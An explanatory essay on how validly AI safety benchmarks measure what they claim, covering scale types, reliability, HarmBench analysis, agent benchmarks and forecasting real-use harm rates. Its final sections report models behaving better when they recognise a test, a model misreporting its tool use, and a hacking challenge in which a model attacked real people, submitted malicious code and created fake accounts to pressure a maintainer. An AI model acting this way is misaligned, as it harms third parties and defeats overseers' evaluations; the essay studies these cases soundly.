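Most safety benchmarks only count passes and failures. Others grade how severe each failure is, often from 1 to 5, and average the grades. That average is meaningful only for some kinds of scale, and Wallach and colleagues list four kinds that AI evaluations use.

| Scale | What the numbers or labels show | Example |
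|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which category something belongs to | Type of harm, such as fraud or harassment |
| Ordinal | Order, but not the distance between steps | Severity grades from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Order and distance, with an arbitrary zero | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order and distance, with a true zero | Number of harmful answers, or money lost |

Averaging makes sense on an interval or ratio scale, because equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in what is being measured. Severity grades are normally only ordinal. A 5 is worse than a 4, but the scale doesn't show whether it is slightly worse or a thousand times worse. When evaluators average the grades, they assume that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

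Suppose model A gives four answers, all of grade 3, and model B gives three answers of grade 2 and one of grade 5. Model A averages 3 and model B averages 2.75, so model B looks safer. Now suppose the five grades correspond to losses of nothing, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million. Model A's answers cause an average loss of $1,000, and model B's about $250,000.

Experts who set the steps between levels don't necessarily make them equal. For the test of how chatbots respond to teenagers' mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues started with four levels of severity, from 0 to 3. They then asked experts how much weight each level should have, and arrived at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The step from level 2 to level 3 is therefore six times as large as the step from level 0 to level 1. On the original scale, four cases at level 2 average 2, while two at level 3, one at level 1 and one at level 0 average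 1.75. With the experts' weights, the first group averages 0.4 and the second 0.525, so the ranking reverses here too.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more answers doesn't remove the error, which comes from assuming equal steps between grades. The paper recommends a statistical model that estimates the distances between grades from the data and allows for some judges being stricter than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also favours models that use only the order of the grades. These models are better for comparing ratings, but the distances they estimate depend on how judges use the grades. The distances don't measure how much damage a grade 5 answer does, so evaluators still need other evidence or a value judgement to decide that.

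Researchers in other fields have argued for decades about whether to treat ratings as evenly spaced numbers. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), they largely agree that this is wrong for ratings on a single question, but they still disagree about scales that combine several questions. Averages can also hide disagreement between judges. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) gives the example of a four-point scale on which one judge disagrees with a statement and another strongly agrees. Their average is "agree", which neither chose. The paper still suggests that averages are useful in practice alongside the separate ratings.

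Some rankings hold however large the steps between grades are, as long as the steps keep the grades in order. If one model has fewer answers than another at or above each grade from 2 to 5, its answers are less severe overall. Readers can check this if evaluators publish the number of answers at each grade. They can then also see model B's one answer of grade 5, which its average of 2.75 does not show.

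## Construct validity: whether the score reflects the concept

The hibiscus company's word count is perfectly reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. But it has no construct validity as a measure of safety, because no evidence supports interpreting it that way.

Researchers can check reliability by running a test again on the same model, or by splitting the questions into two random halves and seeing whether both halves rank the models alike. When people label the answers, researchers can also compare one rater's labels with another's.

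Poor reliability limits validity, because a score that is mostly noise can't follow anything closely. Correlation runs from −1, when two tests put models in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders match. If the errors are random, the highest correlation we should expect between two tests is

highest correlation = √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

With reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, two tests of exactly the same attribute would correlate at only 0.72.

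### Raters who disagree

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop AI safety benchmarks and heard arguments both for reducing disagreement between raters and for preserving it. The developer of a mental health benchmark said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He held group training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer together. Another called reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for validity and wanted the field to work harder on it. A third thought that disagreement was often worth keeping because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and she wanted benchmarks to cover the range of views.

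Both views can be right, because raters disagree for different reasons. Suppose two psychiatrists label the same 100 replies twice, a month apart. If each contradicts a third of their own earlier labels, the labels are noisy, and clearer guidelines should help. If each repeats 95 labels but they agree with each other on only 70, they are applying different standards. Training them until they agree would raise reliability, but it would also settle a dispute about the definition of harm, and the benchmark's users would not know there had been one.

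Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common either view is.

### Four accounts of validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate a test when no perfect test of the same attribute exists to compare it with. Researchers set out a network of predicted relations between the attribute, other attributes and things people can observe, then check the predictions. If models have a general tendency to refuse dangerous requests, for example, a model that scores well on a refusal test in English should also refuse the same requests in French. Its score should rise after safety training, but not after extra training in mathematics. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory behind the prediction may be wrong.

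Samuel Messick, who wrote about validity from the 1960s to the 1990s, treated it as one overall judgement of whether evidence and theory justify what people infer from a score and what they do with it. That judgement includes the consequences of using a test, but he counted bad consequences against validity only when they came from a flaw in what the test measured. For example, a refusal test might lead developers to make their models turn away people who ask about overdoses. Under Messick's view, this would count against the test's validity if it happened because the test left out harmful refusals.

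In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued for a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, correlations with other tests are only evidence of validity, and the consequences of using the test are a separate matter.

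In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane asked people to state what they want to conclude from a score and what they will do as a result, and then to defend each step of the argument. Under this approach, a score can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

The accounts conflict over cases like Berkeley's fever check. Borsboom and his colleagues would call the thermometer valid because temperature exists and causes the reading. On their account, using it to find infected students is a bad policy, but that doesn't make the thermometer invalid. Kane would call the reading invalid for deciding who may come to campus, because the argument fails at the step from temperature to infection. Cronbach and Meehl would reject the reading as a measure of infection because the predicted relation between the two didn't hold. Messick would agree, and would also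 ask whether a normal reading made infected students less careful.

Kane's account suits most decisions about AI, because people use the same safety score for different purposes. Borsboom's is better when someone claims that a score measures one named attribute.

### Kinds of evidence, and how often designers supply it

Researchers who disagree about the theory still collect much the same evidence.

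| Kind of evidence | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the test looks like a test of the concept | A question about Norwegian salmon doesn't look like a test of racial bias |
| Content | Whether the questions cover every important part of the concept | A refusal test in plain English leaves out requests in Morse code |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other tests of the same concept | Two refusal tests rank models in the same order |
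| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from those on tests of other concepts | A bias test doesn't simply rank models by reasoning ability |
| Predictive | Whether scores forecast later behaviour | Models with better scores cause fewer incidents after release |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores | Developers make models refuse harmless medical questions to raise a score |

Many benchmark designers offer no evidence of construct validity. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% came with some. Even a designer's suggestion that the benchmark better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Designers compared their results with another benchmark for a similar concept in 35% of cases, and with a more realistic setting in 31%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Easily obtained data supplied all the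 questions in 12% of the benchmarks and some of them in another 27%.

These counts are moderately reliable. Two reviewers independently classified 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where chance agreement is 0. The review also covered only papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, so it left out companies' private tests. Those may matter more in practice, since the industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed judged deployed systems by user logs, user feedback and attacks by their own testers, and didn't use published benchmarks.

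### Does HarmBench measure one attribute?

HarmBench is a widely used set of prompts designed to elicit harmful output from a model. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford University, includes it in each model's average score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether HarmBench scores reflect a single attribute, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They followed Borsboom's account, in which scores can't measure an attribute unless that attribute underlies them.

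Four of the leaderboard's five datasets might measure this tendency. On three, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, which left too little difference between models to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%. Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave the top grade.

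A model that passes some items and fails others may simply find some harder, so uneven results don't prove that a test measures several attributes. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps to separate the two explanations. It estimates an ability for each model, which here means how strongly the model tends to refuse, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each item. In the two-parameter version,

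chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty and k is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 88% on an item with a discrimination of 2, but only 62% on an item with a discrimination of 0.5, which separates strong models from weak ones less sharply. A three-parameter version adds a floor, the chance that even a model with very low ability will pass.

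If a single attribute drives the results, one ability per model should be enough to predict them. The researchers compared a version with one ability per model to a version with three, one for each type of request. In each of five random splits of the data, they hid a fifth of the results, fitted both versions to the rest and used them to predict the hidden results. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a version gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical probability.

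| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 overstates the case against a single attribute. An even simpler version, with one ability per model and the same discrimination for every item, scored 0.330. The two-parameter version can represent everything the simpler one can, so its poor score of 0.470 probably comes from how it fitted a small set of models. Comparing 0.322 with 0.258 is fairer, and in that comparison the three-ability version still did better on all five splits.

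Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues note that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Ability on these items correlated at only 0.45 with ability on direct requests and 0.60 with ability on requests in context, while those two correlated with each other at 0.79. When the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one on every split, but only slightly. The log-loss was 0.278 with two and 0.293 with one, so the typical probability given to the actual outcome was about 76% instead of 75%.

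So there is a strong case for scoring copyright separately and a much weaker one for separating direct requests from requests in context. Models may still have a general tendency to refuse, but HarmBench's total score mixes that tendency with something else.

### Comparing developers

If refusal ability alone determined the results, two models with the same ability would have the same chance of passing any given item, even if OpenAI built one and Anthropic built the other. Exam boards use this reasoning to find questions that are unfair to one group of students.

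Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models after sorting them into three bands of ability. They simulated 5,000 sets of results with no difference between developers to see how large a gap chance could produce. When they matched models on one overall ability, 13 of the 398 items showed a larger gap than that. When they matched models separately for each type of request, only one item did.

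A single score can produce such gaps when developers have different strengths. If one company's models are strict about copyright and lax about direct requests, and another's are the opposite, their totals may be equal. The first company's models will then look stricter on every copyright item than their total suggests. Comparing models with equal copyright scores removes the gap.

However, the fall from 13 items to one doesn't prove that the two companies' models behave alike. The researchers estimated copyright ability from the same items they checked for gaps, so a real difference between the developers could have been counted as a difference in ability. When they sorted the items by type of harm instead, two cybercrime items still showed a gap. The groups were also small, and models from the same company aren't independent examples because they share much of their training.

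The whole audit also depends on two AI judges and a strict pass mark, and Stewart and colleagues didn't repeat it with HarmBench's original scoring method. The newest models in the audit date from late 2025, so current models might show a different pattern.

### Must a safety score measure a single attribute?

One defence of HarmBench is that it is an index, so it never needed to measure a single attribute. Doctors score newborn babies on heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and add the marks to get an Apgar score out of ten. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that the five marks need not rise and fall together. The total still helps doctors see which babies need attention.

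Measurement theorists call a measure formative when its components make up the construct. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the observations, as heat causes mercury to expand. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) says that convergent and discriminant validity are less helpful for formative measures. Composite concepts are common in AI testing. Bean and colleagues found that 61% of benchmarks defined their target as having several parts.

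Borsboom would deny that a composite score measures an attribute, but on Kane's account it can still be valid for a stated use, which is a good reason not to treat every composite as a failure. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety and that such a ranking is sometimes enough.

But the designers of an index have to defend its weights. HarmBench weights each type of harm by its number of items. It has 100 copyright items and 56 on chemical or biological harm, so copyright counts for nearly twice as much. A model that failed only the copyright items would score 75%, and so would a model that failed only the 56 chemical and biological items and 44 of the 67 cybercrime items. A publisher might prefer the second model even though a public health agency wouldn't.

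VanderWeele (2020) argues in *Constructed measures and causal inference* that the cause of an outcome usually has several parts, which no single number can fully represent. This is a problem for both formative and reflective measures. If it is true of AI harms, the effect of a ten-point rise in a safety index depends on which items improved.

### Benchmarks that share a name

Averaging several benchmarks creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, then looked for factors, or shared dimensions along which the models differ. One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities. Three factors, which the paper named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

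HarmBench and a similar benchmark, SORRY-Bench, ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first two benchmarks and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average would be 67%, higher than that of a model that scored 65% on all three.

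Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the factor names should be interpreted with some caution. The two benchmarks that define "contextual harm" are also the only two of the eight scored by searching answers for fixed strings of text, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

Desai and colleagues found more evidence that methods matter. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Their approach comes from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who proposed in 1959 that psychologists should measure several attributes, each by several methods. Two tests of the same attribute should agree more than two tests that share only a method.

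Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks whose scores varied too little or that had formatting problems. Among the rest, tests of refusal often agreed only weakly with one another, as did tests of bias, and some correlations were negative. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

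Good tests of the same concept can agree weakly, because a concept like bias can have several parts that don't correlate. A test is more worrying when it agrees better with tests of a different concept than with tests of its own. BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, includes a question about a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

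### Choosing a model for an agent

A developer building an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, may choose the underlying model by comparing scores on a single safety benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether four benchmarks could be used interchangeably for that choice. Following Kane, they audited this particular use of the scores, running up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

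In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Only five models had AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models with scores on all three.

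The rankings differed a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm. On R-Judge it was the worst at recognising safe records, labelling only 4% of them correctly. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent.

Poor reliability can't explain the disagreement. When the researchers split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with reliabilities of 0.96 or higher. Two tests of the same attribute with such reliabilities could correlate at about 0.96 or above. (Each model ran only once, so this check leaves out variation between runs.)

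The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm depended on how many models the researchers included. With seven models it was −0.64, which suggested that models good at recognising safe records were more likely to do harm. With 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model correlation also ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company's models they left out, so a modest trade-off remains possible.

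The benchmarks each target a different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of them is invalid. But a developer who replaces one with another may choose a different model.

### An "always unsafe" answer

R-Judge has a further problem with its main metric, F1. This combines precision, the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe:

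F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record unsafe without reading it catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is b, the share of all records that are unsafe. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2 × b × 1 ÷ (b + 1) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe (b = 0.527), so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, even though they could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the program that labels everything unsafe would score 0.947.

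The formula is flawed because it gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of unsafe records that a model labels correctly with the share of safe ones. The program, which labels every record unsafe, would get 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Safety scores that track general capability

Developers often cite a better safety score as evidence that their safety work succeeded. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) doubted many such claims in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared these scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

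Models' capability correlated at 0.82 with their scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, and at 0.81 with their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other at about 0.82. However, more capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear (a correlation of −0.67), and most of the bias tests correlated only weakly with capability. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

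Their models came from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the exact figures are out of date. In a 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues found that such correlations also depend on the metric and the choice of models. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model recognised correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested. Researchers therefore need to recheck a benchmark's correlation with capability for each new group of models.

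The audit also found a safety score that capability doesn't explain. After adjusting for two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models help with forbidden requests when users try to bypass safeguards. With 19 models, the plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence about that behaviour but little evidence about safety in general.

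A safety score can be useful even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer people dangerous advice, and patients benefit whether the improvement comes from safety research or a larger model. But the correlation weakens a developer's claim that its safety work caused the improvement, since a more capable model might have scored just as well without it. To support that claim, the developer could train two copies of the same model, one with the safety work and one without, and compare their scores.

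## From a test rate to a rate in real use

A refusal test can measure refusal accurately and still give the wrong rate for a chatbot's real users. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in the setting people want to draw conclusions about. Suppose a model complies with 1% of the dangerous requests in a test. Testers can expect a similar rate in real use only if they ran enough trials, their inputs resembled those the model will receive, and the model didn't behave differently because it was being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* sets out similar conditions and also covers whether safe behaviour carries over to new wordings of the same request.

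### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in a test of n prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, as with repeated tries at a single request. To find the highest rate that fits a clean result reasonably well, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

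p ≈ 3/n

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers at about 0.6%, or one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would produce no harmful answers.

The same paper calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. It compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p, because developers often claim to have halved a rate. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, and the odds in favour of the lower rate should rise by

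factor = [(1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p)]^n

The table applies this to 520 prompts and a reader who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Higher rate (p) | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Factor | Belief in the higher rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 | 43.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 | 49.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 49.9% |

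When p is 1 in 100, a clean result should lower the reader's belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. When p is 1 in 100,000, it should barely change that belief, because a clean result was almost certain at either rate. Comparing p with zero instead of half of p would raise the factor in the top row to about 186, but would raise the factor in the bottom row to only 1.005.

A single failure in 520 prompts can be reassuring. Testers should expect about five failures if the rate is 1 in 100, and between two and three if it is half that, so one failure favours the lower rate. For very rare harms, a single failure is much more informative than a clean result. If the choice is between a rate of 1 in 100,000 and half that, one failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

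A developer needs more evidence when the stakes are higher. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is safe, the clean result has to shift the odds 100-fold. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1 in 100 and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites the paper examined had 2,100 items, which is enough for common harms but far too few for rare ones.

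These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. If prompts come in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth roughly as much as a smaller number of independent prompts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 520 prompts come in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they give only as much information as about 274 independent prompts. The upper bound then rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

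Testers also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic tested its older model Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported that on four of them (1.2%) the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. However, it had collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad, so readers don't know the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. If one bad response was enough to count against a prompt, that rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

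An expert's attack campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. According to the paper, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. To measure these success rates, developers have to try the campaign on models they already know to be safe or unsafe, and they rarely report doing so. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

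### Rare failures at large scale

If a service answers a billion messages a day and one answer in 100,000 is harmful, it gives 10,000 harmful answers every day. A random sample of 520 of its answers would still contain no harmful ones 99.5% of the time.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did, as an ordinary test does. This probability can be above zero even for a prompt that has never yet produced a harmful answer. They then looked at how the highest probability, p, grows as the number of prompts increases. In many cases, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by about the same factor.

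For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.2 for 10,000 prompts, or a probability of about 0.6%, and once more gives 3.9 for 100,000 prompts, or about 2%. (Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in each sample.)

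They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they calculated how likely a model was to produce a specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than collecting thousands of answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. Some of the others were far off, so the average error was about 50-fold, although nearly all the probabilities were small.

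Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

A developer can use a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten to distinguish one failure a year from thousands a day. But the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the small sample always came from the same source as the large one. Attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, so a forecast based on last month's prompts could be much too low.

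### Weighting failures by what people ask

Even a very large test gives no upper bound for kinds of input that it leaves out, such as requests in Morse code.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with that of 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This difference is a problem for estimating how often ordinary users will get harmful answers. It matters less for claims about attackers, whose requests may be much more like the benchmark prompts, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

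When a test covers the right categories in the wrong proportions, evaluators can reweight the results. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real queries:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real traffic

The published example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Two of the four published results don't follow from the formula.

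| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published exposure | Recomputed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The published table appears to have two entries in the wrong rows. In the paper's appendix, the refusal rate is 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, which gives exposures of 0.0115 and 0.0012 respectively. Whichever refusal rates are correct, sexual content is the largest source of exposure, six to ten times as large as violence. The published table instead puts violence far ahead, which would lead a developer who relied on it to work on the wrong problem first.

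Weighting can also change which model looks safer when evaluators combine categories. It can't change the ranking within one category, because both models' failure rates get the same weight. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus has an average refusal rate of 85% across the four categories, and the smaller version of Llama 3 has 83%. But Opus is weaker on sexual content, by far the most common of the four, so its exposures add up to 20 unrefused queries per 1,000, compared with about 14 for Llama 3.

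The formula gives the right exposure only under several assumptions:

- The model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, which may be blunter or more extreme.
- The benchmark and the traffic data use the same definition of each category.
- Every refusal prevents exposure, and every other reply causes it. A kind and sensible reply to someone who mentions self-harm would count as a failure.
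- The people in the traffic data ask for the same things as the service's own users, and they don't rephrase a request and try again after a refusal.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, and they use it to show the size of the effect rather than to estimate risk precisely. Their exposure figures also don't account for how much damage each answer does, so they can't show whether Opus or Llama 3 is safer overall.

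### Replaying real conversations

Developers with access to users' conversations can avoid many of these assumptions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often they will occur in real use. After release, the researchers check the forecast by using the same grader on real traffic.

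The researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates for GPT-5.4. Across this model and two earlier ones, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The replays also correctly predicted whether the rate of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

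A simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, was harder to beat. The replays were more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their average score was no better. Many of the rates had hardly changed between models, which favours the simple forecast. But the replays were more accurate for eight of the 11 rates that changed by at least half.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, so that the inputs matched real use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the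 largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Representative inputs are therefore not enough for an accurate forecast if the model's tools work differently in the test.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three, even though the conversations dated from 2023 and 2024. The errors were about 37 times larger for agentic misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, because WildChat contains little agentic work. This is some support for using WildChat to study ordinary chat, but it doesn't directly test the prevalences that Yu and colleagues took from it.

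The rule of three also applies to replays. If testers replay 100,000 conversations, a misbehaviour must occur in about three of every 100,000 for them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests for rare but severe harms and replays for predicting behaviour in everyday traffic. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates, so both would omit any kind of lie that it never detects.

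### When a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to identify which records of its own behaviour came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily mention being tested in its written reasoning while working. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In a well-known coding test, its reasoning never mentioned one, although GPT-5.2 had recognised every record from that test as a test when asked.

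OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of being evaluated. The site also describes an experiment that suppressed a model's awareness of being in a test. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, so the ordinary test had made the model look better than it was.

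An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that the error can also go the other way. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

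Nine in 43 is 21%, but that rate doesn't predict how often this would happen with ordinary users. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet and switched off its safeguards against hacking, a combination that UK AISI says the general public doesn't get. The model may also have attacked more readily because it took its targets for part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that explanation by rerunning the task in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The model's stated belief may therefore have been an excuse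 for the attacks rather than their cause. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says that it is in a simulation.

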